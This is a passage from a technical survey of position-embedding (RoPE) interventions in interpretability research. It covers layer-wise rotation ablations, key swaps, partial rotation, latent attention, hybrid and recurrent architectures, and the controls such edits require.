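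Attention among the 50 action tokens is bidirectional, so there is no causal mask among them to provide position information. If a query spread its attention evenly over the actions, the two end tokens would together get 2/50 of it, or 0.040. Zheng and colleagues compared the measured share with this figure. They excluded the attention an end token receives from itself and its immediate neighbour, which could be high simply because the tokens are close together.

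They then took the unrotated queries and keys from a normal run and recalculated one layer's attention with different rotations. One version had no rotation, and another shifted the positions by 25, which gave the two extreme positions to tokens 24 and 25 in the middle of the chunk. The table shows the results halfway through the refinement.

| Layer | Normal rotation | No rotation | Shifted: original end tokens | Shifted: tokens 24 and 25 |
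|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.073 |
| 12 | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 0.061 |

In layer 0, removing the rotation eliminates the extra attention, and moving the extreme positions moves the extra attention with them. In layer 12, removing the rotation changes almost nothing. A researcher who had edited only layer 12 could have concluded that the end tokens attract attention because of their content rather than their position.

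The unrotated queries and keys in layer 12 are enough to produce the extra attention, but they come from hidden states that layers 0 to 11 built using rotations. Zheng and colleagues therefore also removed the rotation from those layers and recomputed the hidden states. The next table comes from a slightly different sample of runs.

| | Layer 12 keeps its rotation | Layer 12 has no rotation |
|---|---|---|
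| Layers 0–11 keep theirs | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Layers 0–11 have none | 0.068 | 0.041 |

Removing the earlier rotations eliminates most of the extra attention. The share returns to the uniform level only if layer 12's rotation is also removed, because that rotation can produce some extra attention by itself, as in layer 0. Its contribution can't be seen while the earlier rotations are in place.

A token at either end of a chunk can acquire a distinctive hidden state because it has neighbours on only one side. Suppose an early head attends equally to the tokens immediately before and after the query. For token 20, it averages the values of tokens 19 and 21, but for token 0, it can only copy the value of token 1. A later layer could detect this difference in content without using any rotation.

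A single-layer edit is even more misleading in layer 16. Removing only that layer's rotation raised the share from 0.073 to 0.186, as though RoPE directed attention away from the ends. Removing the rotation from the earlier layers as well lowered the share to 0.040. Layer 16's own rotation apparently offsets much of a preference for the ends that earlier rotations created.

Zheng and colleagues also narrowed down which earlier rotations matter for layer 12. Removing these rotations from the image and instruction tokens lowered the share only from 0.165 to 0.154, while removing them from the action tokens lowered it to 0.040. Removing them from just the two end tokens lowered it from 0.164 to 0.080. The same edit to tokens 24 and 25 lowered it only to 0.154.

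Comparing the edits to the end and middle tokens is useful because they disturb the network by similar amounts. The end-token edit changed the unrotated queries and keys in layer 12 by a root-mean-square difference of 0.170, and the middle-token edit changed them by 0.129. Removing the rotation from all the action tokens changed them by 0.550 and had three times as much effect on the robot's final actions as the end-token edit. This wider edit shows that the extra attention depends on earlier rotations, but it also disrupts much else.

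The balance between current and earlier rotations also depends on the refinement step. Near the start of refinement, removing only layer 12's rotation reduces the share from 0.133 to 0.069, so a single-layer edit would have shown a large effect. At the last step, removing the earlier rotations still leaves a share of about 0.060, possibly because the input then consists of nearly finished actions, and actions at the start of a movement may differ systematically from those at its end.

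All of these results concern attention rather than behaviour. Blocking attention to either end token in every layer changed the robot's success rate by 3.2 percentage points over 250 attempts, which is within the margin of error. Replacing the directions of the value vectors of two tokens near the start of the chunk reduced the success rate by 28.4 points. The rotation can therefore cause a visible attention pattern that matters little for the task.

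The findings come from one trained model and may not carry over to models with a causal mask. In a small test of SmolVLA, a robot model with causal attention among its actions, Zheng and colleagues found no comparable excess at the ends. Removing the rotation increased the ends' share.

### Later layers can rebuild position

Editing only early layers lets the model recover some of the position information that the edit removed, because every later layer applies the rotation again.

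In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) measured this recovery in networks that divide an image into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. They tested whether patches close together on the grid have similar hidden states. Because neighbouring patches often look alike, the researchers first shuffled the image content and left the positions in place. They scaled the result so that a model with no rotations scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

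When the rotations were removed from the first six of twelve layers and kept in the last six, the measure recovered to between 0.50 and 0.71 by the last layer in the four models studied. The comparison was the reverse edit, which kept the rotations only in the first six layers.

| Model | Rotations only in the last six layers | Rotations only in the first six layers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.71 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
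| DINOv3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.35 |

The sums exceed 1 because each half of the network can produce some of the structure that the other half produces. In the ViT-B model, removing the early rotations eliminates 29 per cent of the structure, so a researcher might attribute that much to the early layers, while one who kept only those rotations would attribute 48 per cent to them.

Mannes and colleagues also found that the edge of the image helps these models determine absolute position. In the fifth layer, a probe identified the row and column of border patches with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 14 to 56 per cent for interior patches. This fits the explanation of why the ends of the robot's action chunk become distinctive.

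In language models, too, the effects of position build up from layer to layer. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) found that hidden states for the same input at different positions diverged more in later layers. To test what this means for position interventions, Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, compared the effect of reordering a prompt in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with that of rotating frozen keys to their new positions.

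In layer 0, the new rotations accounted for essentially all of the change in the attention output. In layers 14 and 21, 94 to 98 per cent of the change came from the different hidden states that the model computes for a reordered prompt, measured along the direction of the total change. Rotating frozen keys in a deep layer is therefore a poor substitute for moving the text, even if the edit has no errors.

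### Crossing content with rotation

The robot experiment removed the rotation from whole layers. An experiment can also combine the unrotated query from one run with the rotation from another to test whether a head depends on one of them or both.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, did this with ESM2-8M, a protein model with six layers of 20 heads each that predicts hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 test sequences, which included random strings. The model did not predict methionine when they hid an amino acid further inside a sequence.

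Much of this behaviour depends on one head in layer 6. When the first amino acid is masked, the mask token attends to the start token through this head, which adds a vector that favours methionine. The start token's key and value are nearly the same wherever the mask is, so the difference must come from the mask token's query.

Jedryszek and Crook ran the model with an internal amino acid hidden and replaced parts of this query with parts from the run with the first amino acid hidden. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model then predicted methionine. The last column gives the increase in methionine's margin, which is its logit minus the highest competing logit.

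| Query content from | Rotation for | Methionine predicted | Rise in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| internal position | internal position | 0% | 0 |
| first position | internal position | 34% | 1.43 |
| internal position | first position | 1% | 0.31 |
| first position | first position | 93% | 4.09 |

The separate effects on the margin add up to 1.74, much less than the 4.09 from changing both. The remaining 2.35 appears only when the right content and the right rotation occur together.

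The positional share of the effect is therefore defined only for a given order of edits. Changing the rotation adds 0.31 (8 per cent of the total) if the researcher does it before changing the content, and 2.66 (65 per cent) if the researcher does it afterwards. Both calculations are correct, but no single edit produces their average of 36 per cent.

Such an interaction is unsurprising, since each coordinate pair adds to the score the product of its query and key lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In the head's fastest pair, the query piece has a length of 1.14 at the first position and 0.15 at an internal one, and its cosine with the start token's key falls from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that content determined only the length and rotation only the angle. For a key of length 1, restoring the first-position length alone would give a score of about 0,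 restoring the angle alone 0.12, and restoring both 0.91.

The angle depends on content as well as rotation. *LLM Biases* (2026) makes the same point about the general formula for rotary scores, and uses an approximation to isolate a positional factor. Jedryszek and Crook instead attribute 39 per cent of the difference in score to the query's length and 61 per cent to its direction. These figures are averages of two calculations, one that takes the internal query as its reference and one that takes the first-position query. The share for length is 15 or 62 per cent, depending on the reference. The share for direction doesn't measure the effect of rotation alone, because the query's content also affects its direction.

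#### Content that earlier rotations produced

The 1 per cent result for rotation alone applies only to the last head's own rotation, so it doesn't show that position hardly matters. The query content that the researchers copied from the other run also depended on position, because earlier heads had used their rotations to build it.

To test this, Jedryszek and Crook left the query content unchanged and applied the rotation for the first position in more of the model's heads. The model recomputed everything that followed.

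| Heads that receive the first-position rotation | Methionine predicted at internal positions |
|---|---|
| The layer-6 head only | 0.7% |
| Three earlier heads and layer 6 | 40.7% |
| All 60 heads in layers 1, 4 and 5, and layer 6 | 88.8% |

Changing only the rotations restores most of the behaviour, provided the edit includes the layers where the model builds the query. This agrees with the finding at the robot's layer 12, where the "content" also contained the results of earlier rotations. The protein experiment goes further because it recreates the behaviour at a position where it normally does not occur, whereas the robot experiment only removes an attention pattern.

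#### Removing a rotation or using the wrong one

When the first amino acid was masked, removing its rotation in any single layer did not stop the model from predicting methionine. Jedryszek and Crook point out that removing the rotation differs from applying an internal position's rotation, which can turn the query away from the start token's key.

A further reason is that removing a rotation itself changes position. The rotation for position 0 is the identity, $R(0) = I$, so a query without a rotation behaves as though it were at position 0. In this model, the start token has index 0 and the first amino acid has index 1. Removing the rotation from the first amino acid's token therefore moves it by only one position relative to the start token, while the same edit moves an amino acid at index 11 by eleven positions.

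This helps explain a result from a reduced version of the model, in which the researchers kept only the components needed to predict methionine. With normal rotations, the reduced model predicted methionine at 41 per cent of internal positions. Without rotations, it did so at all of them, which makes sense if every query is then compared with the start token as though the offset between them were zero. Removing the rotations from the full model had no such effect, because other components favoured other amino acids strongly enough to prevent it.

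Testing only one shift size can also be misleading. When Jedryszek and Crook gradually changed the rotation of the layer-6 head's query, methionine's margin rose and fell about every six tokens, close to the 6.3 tokens that the head's fastest pair takes to complete a turn. A researcher who tested only a shift of six tokens could have concluded that this head's rotation did not matter.

### Swapping keys while the values stay in place

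Swapping the keys of two tokens seems like a simple way to swap their positions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a swap to study how Llama 3.1 8B continues a sequence of numbers.

The task cannot be solved by copying an earlier number. In one example, the sequence contains "411, 417, 409" and, much later, ends with "444, 450". The differences between successive numbers repeat. The last difference is +6, and the earlier +6, from 411 to 417, was followed by −8, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442. Each number is a single token, with "417" at index 25 and "409" at index 27.

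Other experiments in the paper suggest that the model stores the −8 in the hidden state of "409" and retrieves it at the end of the sequence. To test whether the model retrieves it by position, the researchers swapped the keys of tokens 25 and 27 from a chosen layer onward and left the values in place. If the swap fully redirected the retrieval, the model would use +6 instead of −8 and answer 456.

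The swap raised the probability of the answer based on +6 and lowered that of the correct answer, but the correct answer was still more probable. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that position contributes to the retrieval but does not override the information stored in the values.

They ran the edit on 100 sequences that the model had completed exactly. Across all 10,000 sequences, the model's average error was 4.3. Repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5 if the differences, which range from 1 to 9 in size, are equally common. The result therefore describes cases where the model succeeds, not how it usually handles the task.

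#### Before or after the rotation

Whether the swap tests position depends on what the exchanged keys contain. The paper defines $K_n$ as the key after the rotation for position $n$ and describes the edit as exchanging $K_{25}$ and $K_{27}$. Taken literally, this means the researchers exchanged rotated keys, but the notation is the only evidence because the paper does not name the tensor their code edited.

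Let $u_{25}$ and $u_{27}$ be the unrotated keys. The next table shows what each possible swap would do to two hypothetical heads that normally retrieve −8. One head matches only the content of the keys, and the other attends to a fixed position regardless of the token there.

| Edit | Key for the value +6 | Key for the value −8 | Content-only head retrieves | Position-only head retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
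| None | $R(25)u_{25}$ | $R(27)u_{27}$ | −8 | −8 |
| Swap rotated keys | $R(27)u_{27}$ | $R(25)u_{25}$ | +6 | +6 |
| Swap unrotated keys | $R(25)u_{27}$ | $R(27)u_{25}$ | +6 | −8 |
| Swap rotations only | $R(27)u_{25}$ | $R(25)u_{27}$ | −8 | +6 |

A rotated key encodes both content and position. Swapping rotated keys redirects both heads, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. The probability of 456 would have risen even if the model had found the right difference entirely by content.

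If the code swapped unrotated keys instead, the result would be evidence that content contributes to the retrieval, because that swap leaves the positions unchanged. In either case, the result does not show that position contributes.

The tokens are also only two positions apart, and over that distance the slower half of Llama's pairs turn by less than 0.003 radians each. In a head that relies on those pairs, almost all of the difference between the two rotated keys comes from their content, not their positions.

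An experimenter could isolate position by multiplying the rotated key of token 25 by $R(2)$ and that of token 27 by $R(-2)$. This produces the last row of the table.

The correct answer may have stayed ahead for reasons other than the information in the values. The swap affected only tokens 25 and 27, so the comma after "409", which could have stored the −8, kept its original key. Some of the information could also have reached the final token before the first edited layer.

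#### What holding the values fixed does

For any one query, swapping rotated keys simply exchanges the two attention weights. Let these be $a$ for token 25 and $b$ for token 27. The head's output then changes by

$$(b - a)(v_{25} - v_{27})$$

Exchanging only the values of two tokens changes their combined contribution by the same amount as exchanging only their keys. Suppose the attention weights are 0.1 and 0.8, and the values are single numbers, +6 and −8. The original contribution is $0.6 - 6.4 = -5.8$. Either swap makes it $4.8 - 0.8 = 4.0$, an increase of 9.8. Exchanging both keys and values leaves the contribution at −5.8, although adding the two separate effects would predict an increase of 19.6.

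Huang and colleagues give the general formula for the missing term. If $\alpha_j$ and $\alpha_j'$ are the attention weights before and after the key edit, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the change in a value, the interaction is

$$C_{KV} = \sum_j (\alpha_j' - \alpha_j)\,\varepsilon_j$$

In the example, the interaction is −19.6, which cancels the sum of the separate effects. Huang and colleagues also measured its importance in two Qwen models by replacing keys and values together and predicting the effect on the answer. Including the interaction cut the average prediction error more than ninefold in each of six settings. In layer 21 of the larger model, on a retrieval task, the error fell from 0.108 to 0.008.

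An edit that keeps the values fixed therefore measures the effect of redirecting attention among the original values. If an effect also involves the values, this edit does not measure the keys' share of it, for the same reason that the protein model has no unique positional share.

Editing a key can also affect more heads than intended. In the model studied in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), four query heads share each set of keys, so changing a stored key affects all four. The experiment avoids this by recalculating one head's attention scores with the replacement keys and leaving everything else unchanged. A position intervention could test one head at a time in the same way.

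### Matching the edit to the question

The table lists the edits from these experiments, together with the rotation-only swap that would isolate position in the number task.

| Edit | What it changes | What it leaves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change the rotation in one layer, with the unrotated queries and keys fixed | That layer's attention scores | Position information that earlier layers stored in the hidden states | Does this layer's own rotation produce its attention pattern? |
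| Remove or change the rotation in all earlier layers and recompute | The hidden states that enter the layer | The layer's own rotation and any causal mask | Does the pattern depend on earlier rotations? |
| Remove the rotation in early layers and restore it later | Position information in the early layers | The later layers' ability to rebuild it | How much position information can the later layers recover? |
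| Combine query content from one run with the rotation from another | One part of a head's query at a time | Keys, values and other heads | Does the head need the content, the rotation or both? |
| Swap rotated keys, with values fixed | Which value each attention weight applies to | The combination of content and position in each key | Does the answer change if attention goes to the other value? |
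| Swap unrotated keys, with values fixed | The key content at each position | Apparent positions and values | Does the head select a token by its key's content? |
| Swap only the keys' rotations | The keys' apparent positions | Key content and values | Does the head select a token by its apparent position? |

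## Models in which rotation covers only part of the computation

Changing a key's rotation fully changes a token's position only if the model rotates every coordinate of every key in every layer. Many recent open models rotate only a fraction of each key, leave whole layers unrotated, or replace most of their attention layers with a different kind of layer. In these models, the edit changes the token's position in one part of the network, while the rest still processes the token at its original position.

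### Heads that rotate some of their coordinates

In the Pythia models, each head rotates a quarter of its coordinates. A query or key in Pythia-1B has 256 entries, of which 64 rotate and 192 do not. With $q_r$ and $k_r$ for the rotated entries and $q_u$ and $k_u$ for the others, the score is

$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big[q_u^{\top}k_u + q_r^{\top}R(n-m)\,k_r\Big]$$

A position intervention changes only the second term, which comes from the rotated entries. Rotation preserves the lengths of $q_r$ and $k_r$, so moving a token can't change its score by more than $2|q_r||k_r|/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose the unrotated entries contribute 5 to the correct token's score and 2 to a wrong token's, and the rotated entries can add anything from −1 to 1. The correct token then scores at least 4 and the wrong one at most 3 wherever they are placed, so a position intervention can't make this head score the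 wrong token higher.

The code for the edit has to select the 64 rotated entries first and treat them as a separate vector. In Pythia's split layout, entry 0 pairs with entry 32, not entry 128. The frequencies are also computed with $d = 64$, so the second pair turns by 0.75 radians per token rather than the 0.93 that $d = 256$ would give.

Gemma 4, a 2026 model family from Google, uses partial rotation in its global layers (Enouen and Galhotra, *Shifting Mechanisms*, 2026). It uses p-RoPE, a method proposed by Barbero and colleagues that stops the slowest pairs from rotating. Pythia instead spreads the whole range of frequencies over the entries that rotate. For a 256-entry head with a base of 10,000 and a quarter of its entries rotating, the slowest rotating pair turns by 0.00013 radians per token in Pythia's method and by 0.11 in p-RoPE. A move of five tokens would therefore turn every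 rotating pair by at least half a radian under p-RoPE, but would hardly turn Pythia's slow pairs.

Models seem to need little rotation to train well. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotating as little as 10 per cent of the dimensions can match full RoPE in learning speed and final loss, depending on the architecture and text length. Rotating far fewer dimensions, or none, slowed training and sometimes made the loss jump.

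### A head that finds matching brackets

With partial rotation, the two terms of the score come from separate coordinates, so an experimenter can compute attention from either term alone. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) did this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* for a head in layer 14 of Pythia-1B that helps the model close brackets.

The task uses strings of nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")", so the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Pythia-1B's top prediction is the correct closing bracket about 60 per cent of the time. Removing this head's output along the directions that distinguish the closing brackets lowers accuracy by 8.2 percentage points.

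Ji and colleagues counted how often the matching opening bracket received more of the head's attention than any other token. They used 256 strings and averaged over matching distances from 2 to 24.

| Coordinates used for the scores | Matching bracket gets the most attention |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| The 192 unrotated ones | 15.27% |
| The 64 rotated ones | 0.041% |

These percentages describe where attention peaks, not how often the model answers correctly. The unrotated coordinates alone retain 87 per cent of the head's success, so the head relies mostly on content.

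The last figure is well below chance, so the rotated coordinates by themselves must consistently favour tokens other than the matching bracket. In the test's 80-token windows, choosing a visible token at random would find the bracket at least 1.25 per cent of the time, about thirty times as often as the rotated coordinates do. Yet adding them to the unrotated coordinates raises success by 2.3 percentage points. They may help to choose among tokens that already match by content, much as rotation in the protein model had a large effect only when combined with the right query content.

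In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the matching bracket's key with one from another string. The new key came from a different type of opening bracket at the same position, so its rotation was the same. Over 6,212 pairs of queries and replacement keys, average attention to that position fell by about two thirds, from 0.1833 to 0.0632. The drop must come from the key's content, but the bracket's type may not explain all of it, because the other string also had different brackets before that point. A replacement key of the same type would show how much those other differences matter.

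Unrotated coordinates can still carry position information, because the head reads hidden states produced by 14 earlier layers, which apply their own rotations and the causal mask. In layer 2, a linear probe already explained 59 per cent of the variance in distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Unrotated coordinates in layer 14 could use such information, and editing that layer's rotation would not remove it.

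### Latent attention

DeepSeek's models also have rotated and unrotated coordinates, but compute them separately. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, uses multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the key-value cache. For each token, a layer computes one compressed vector $c_n$ with 512 entries, from which each of the 128 heads can reconstruct its own key $W_K c_n$ and value.

The saving depends on never having to reconstruct the keys. Without rotation, the software can move the key matrix to the query's side:

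$$q^{\top}W_K c_n = (W_K^{\top}q)^{\top}c_n$$

It computes $W_K^{\top}q$ once and compares the result directly with every stored $c_n$. If RoPE rotated these keys, the score would be $q^{\top}R(n-m)W_K c_n$. The matrix between $q$ and $c_n$ would then differ for every distance, and the shortcut would fail. DeepSeek therefore leaves these keys unrotated and adds a short key of 64 entries, $k_n^{r}$, which does rotate. All heads in the layer share it, although each has its own rotated query:

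$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{192}}\Big[(W_K^{\top}q^{u}_m)^{\top}c_n + (q^{r}_m)^{\top}R(n-m)\,k^{r}_n\Big]$$

The 192 is the sum of 128 unrotated and 64 rotated query entries.

To move a token, the experimenter multiplies its short key by $R(\delta)$ and leaves $c_n$ unchanged. R1 has 61 layers, so moving a token in every layer takes only 61 rotations. Each rotation affects all 128 heads in its layer, so testing a single head requires recomputing that head's scores with the rotated key while keeping the original key for the others.

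Swapping cache entries is riskier here. Exchanging the $c_n$ of two tokens exchanges their values as well as most of their key content, so it can't be used to swap keys while keeping values fixed. Exchanging the short keys swaps content as well as position, because the model computes $k_n^{r}$ from the token's hidden state. The swap of rotated keys in the number-sequence experiment has the same problem.

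### Layers without rotation and layers with a window

Other models use RoPE in only some layers. Enouen and Galhotra list SmolLM3, a 2025 model with 3 billion parameters, as having one layer without position encoding for every three that use RoPE. In the unrotated layers, the attention score is $q^{\top}k/\sqrt{d}$, so changing position numbers does not directly affect it, and code that multiplies the keys by $R(\delta)$ adds a rotation that those layers don't use. An experimenter can change position information in these layers only indirectly, by editing the rotated layers before them and recomputing the hidden states.

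Command R7B combines this with sliding windows. Three out of every four layers are local, using RoPE and letting a token attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Every fourth layer is global, with access to the whole text but no rotation.

A local layer's window is part of the mask, and the usual implementations define it by sequence index:

$$i - w < j \le i$$

where $w$ is the window size. Gemma 3, from 2025, has a window of 1,024 tokens in five of every six layers. A query at index 5,000 can attend there to indexes 3,977 to 5,000. Giving a key at index 3,000 an apparent position of 4,900 does not bring it into view. Moving a key the other way, from 4,900 to 3,000, does not hide it. The query still attends to it, but at an offset of 2,000, although the layer's window never allows more than 1,023. Bringing a distant token into view takes a change to the mask as well. If an implementation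 derives the window from position numbers instead, the same edit changes both rotation and access, so the experimenter should check.

In Command R7B, the two restrictions can guarantee a null result. Suppose the context is frozen and a fact stands 6,000 tokens before the question. The local layers can't attend to it, and the global layers don't use its position number, so rotating its keys won't change the answer even if the model relies heavily on position. Closer facts can also be a problem, because in every hybrid with local and global layers that Enouen and Galhotra tested, the layer they identified as retrieving the answer was global. In Command R7B, that layer has no rotation to edit.

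#### Does order of mention survive?

The same paper tested whether such designs change how models retrieve facts, using the patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues and lists of 20 groups. It computed the ratio of answers that follow place in the list to answers that follow the lexical or reflexive mechanism. This ratio was at least 0.59 in 13 models that use ordinary RoPE in every layer and at most 0.53 in nine models that vary position encoding between layers.

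The gap is small, and the second group is broad enough to include Gemma 3, which rotates every layer but uses different bases for local and global layers. The models also differ in size and training data. A comparison of three 665-million-parameter models, trained with the same settings on 100 billion tokens, is better evidence. Two of these models use windowed attention, alternating local layers that have a 128-token window with global layers.

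| Design | Place in list ÷ other two mechanisms | Probe accuracy for place in list | Picks the right one of four keys | Returns all values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE everywhere | 0.30 | 94.8% | 97.0% | 35.0% |
| Windows, RoPE everywhere | 0.40 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 44.0% |
| Windows, no rotation in global layers | 0.14 | 82.7% | 88.2% | 80.8% |

Removing the rotation from the global layers halved the use of order, while windows alone did not reduce it. When the four keys shared two of their four words, accuracy in picking the right key fell to 84.6 per cent in the first model and 57.4 per cent in the third, which is consistent with the third relying more on content. Removing the rotation therefore helps when the model must collect everything relevant, but hurts when it must exclude similar alternatives.

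Enouen and Galhotra suggest that order is harder to learn when layers with explicit position information see only part of the text. However, at roughly seven tokens per statement, a test list of 20 statements is only about 140 tokens long, so a 128-token window covers most of it. If their explanation is right, the restriction must matter mainly during training on long texts, not while the model reads these lists. Enouen and Galhotra propose testing the explanation by training models with different window sizes.

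Even in the third model, the probe identified an item's place far more often than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Confining rotation to local layers reduces the information about order but does not eliminate it.

### Recurrent layers

Some models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer does not compare a query with stored keys. It keeps a running state and updates it at each token. In the simplest case,

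$$S_t = a\,S_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the current token's contribution and $a$ is a number below 1 that makes older contributions fade. At index $t$, a token from index $n$ still contributes $a^{t-n}u_n$. Order enters through the number of updates since then, and there is no position number to change.

With $a = 0.9$, "Thailand" at index 8 retains 53 per cent of its strength in the recurrent layers when the model reaches the final question mark at index 14. Changing its apparent position to 3 in the attention layers increases its offset from the question mark to 11 in those layers only. Its strength in the recurrent layers stays at 53 per cent, whereas an actual distance of 11 would reduce it to 31 per cent.

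Qwen3.5 4B, a 2026 model, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and its attention layers use p-RoPE, which rotates only some coordinates. A rotary edit therefore affects only those coordinates, in a quarter of the layers. IBM's Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine recurrent layers for every attention layer and uses no rotation, so a token has no apparent position to edit.

A closer equivalent of a frozen position intervention would be to save each token's update, swap two of them and rerun the recurrence. In real models $a$ varies with the token, so the experimenter must also decide whether to move each token's fading rate along with its update. Swapping updates changes the order in which the layer receives them, which is a different edit from changing a rotation.

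Enouen and Galhotra also ran a preliminary test on these models. The ratio for place in the list was 0.72 in Qwen3.5 and 0.60 in Granite, both within the range of ordinary RoPE models. Nearly half of Granite's answers fitted none of the three mechanisms, so its ratio describes only part of its behaviour. But a model without rotation can evidently still retrieve items by order of mention.

### Images with several position numbers

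Models that read images often give each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025, divides the 64 pairs of each head among them. The score becomes

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_i |q_i|\,|k_i|\cos\big(\phi_i + \Delta_{a(i)}\theta_i\big)$$

where $a(i)$ is the axis assigned to pair $i$ and $\Delta_{a(i)}$ is the offset along that axis. For text all three numbers are equal, which gives ordinary RoPE.

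Suppose five text tokens precede an image of four rows and four columns of tokens. The text tokens have positions 0 to 4. Every image token has time position 5, while the height and width positions each run from 5 to 8. The next text token has position 9, although 21 tokens come before it. Apparent position therefore differs from sequence index even without an intervention, so an experimenter who calculates a shift from sequence indexes will get it wrong.

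Moving an image token down one row means rotating only the height pairs by one position. Moving the whole image relative to the text means adding the same shift along all three axes (time, height and width). Equal shifts along different axes produce different rotations in Qwen2.5-VL, which assigns the 16 fastest pairs to time, the next 24 to height and the slowest 24 to width. With its base of 1 million, a move of 20 rows turns the fastest height pair by 0.63 radians, but a move of 20 columns turns the fastest width pair by only 0.004. Because the second rotation is so small, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model does not use horizontal position. Qwen3-VL, also from 2025, interleaves the axes so that each has fast and slow pairs.

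The image tokens also come from a separate vision network, which applies its own rotations for row and column before the language model runs. Editing the language model's rotations leaves this row and column information in the tokens' hidden states.

### Removing the rotation from a trained model

DroPE, which Gelberg and colleagues published in December 2025, removes the rotation from every layer of a trained model and then continues training on texts of the original length. In the experiment described earlier, with a model of about half a billion parameters, this further training took up the last 2 billion of 16 billion tokens. SmolLM-360M, which had already trained on 600 billion tokens, regained more than 95 per cent of its performance on standard tests after less than 5 billion more. The researchers trained SmolLM-1.7B and Llama2-7B on 20 billion tokens after removing the rotation.

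The half-billion-parameter model had lower final perplexity when rotation was removed later in training. Perplexity was 23.77 without rotation from the start, 22.42 when rotation stopped halfway through training, and 21.73 when it stopped near the end. Keeping rotation throughout gave 21.72. Rotation seems to matter more for learning than for the finished model's predictions on text of ordinary length.

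The retraining can also be unstable. At the highest learning rate tested on SmolLM-360M, the final loss was 2.50 with normalised queries and keys but 6.33 without them. At lower rates, the model did slightly better without normalisation.

DroPE is designed to handle longer texts, and its results on them depend on the test. At twice the training length, the retrained SmolLM-360M found a hidden number in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the original model with YaRN and no further training. On the full LongBench set of long-text tasks, their averages were much closer, at 13.8 and 13.1 respectively. For longer inputs, the researchers also multiplied DroPE's attention scores by a constant fitted to text of the target length.

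Retraining a model with DroPE tests something different from switching off rotations in a finished model. Tests by Oka and colleagues showed that Llama-2's original weights depend on the rotation. After 20 billion tokens of retraining, a Llama-2 model could work without rotation, but the retraining had changed its weights and possibly the way it finds and links facts. A DroPE model therefore cannot serve as the "no position" control for the model it came from.

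## Unfamiliar positions and the controls they require

A position intervention is informative about the normal model only if the edited model still works in much the same way. It may not, because the edit can create arrangements of positions that never occurred in training. If the answer changes, the model may have been using position, or its attention may have broken down for some other reason. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have got the same information elsewhere.

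### Arrangements that never occur in training

In the prompt about Alice and Bob, moving "Thailand" from position 8 to position 3 puts two tokens at position 3 and leaves position 8 empty. The final question mark then has two keys at offset 11 and none at offset 6. An offset of 11 is common in training, so only the combination of a shared offset and a missing one is new.

How much this matters depends on the attention head. A head that matches content may work as before, but a head that attends to a fixed offset may split its attention weight between two tokens or have no token at that offset.

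A moved key can also end up at a later position than the query. Suppose the experimenter moves "Alice" from position 0 to position 9 and recomputes the model's hidden states. The causal mask follows the sequence index, so "France" at position 3 can still attend to "Alice", but the offset is now −6. A language model with a causal mask is never trained on negative offsets.

Reversing the sign of an offset $r$ changes a coordinate pair's contribution to the score in proportion to

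$$\cos(\phi + r\theta) - \cos(\phi - r\theta) = -2\sin\phi\,\sin r\theta$$

where $\phi$ is the angle from key to query before rotation. If $\phi$ is zero, the reversal makes no difference. But take the earlier example of a pair that turns by 0.5 radians per token, with the query 1.5 radians behind the key. Its cosine is 1 at an offset of 3 and −0.99 at an offset of −3, so a key that would have had the highest possible score three places back has almost the lowest three places ahead.

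Feng and Steinhardt's swap did not create negative offsets, because they used the edited positions only when the question's tokens attended to the context, and those positions still placed both names before the question.

A related experiment reversed the text instead of the position numbers. Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, used a RoPE model with a causal mask to train a scorer that predicts whether a partly finished solution to a maths problem will reach the correct answer. Its ROC-AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.61 on finished solutions in normal order. It fell to 0.500 when they reversed the token order, in a test that also included unfinished solutions.

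Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the sign of the offsets, because a word's former right-hand neighbours are now on its left. However, the reversed tokens got ordinary position numbers, so no key came after its query and the rotation never used a negative offset. The reversed text was also unlike anything the model had seen. A scorer that cannot process reversed text will perform at chance whether or not it normally uses word order to score solutions, so the result could reflect general disruption. Reversing only the position numbers, and not the text, would be closer to a position intervention.

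### One moved key changes every weight

An edit affects more than the moved token even when it creates no unusual offsets. In the earlier example with three visible tokens, suppose moving "Thailand" lowers its score from 2 to 0.

| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thailand" | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.21 |
| "France" | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.58 |
| "Alice" | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 |

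The key and score of "France" are the same as before, but its weight has more than doubled. If $t$ is the moved token, the weight of every other token $j$ becomes

$$\alpha_j' = \alpha_j\,\frac{1-\alpha_t'}{1-\alpha_t}$$

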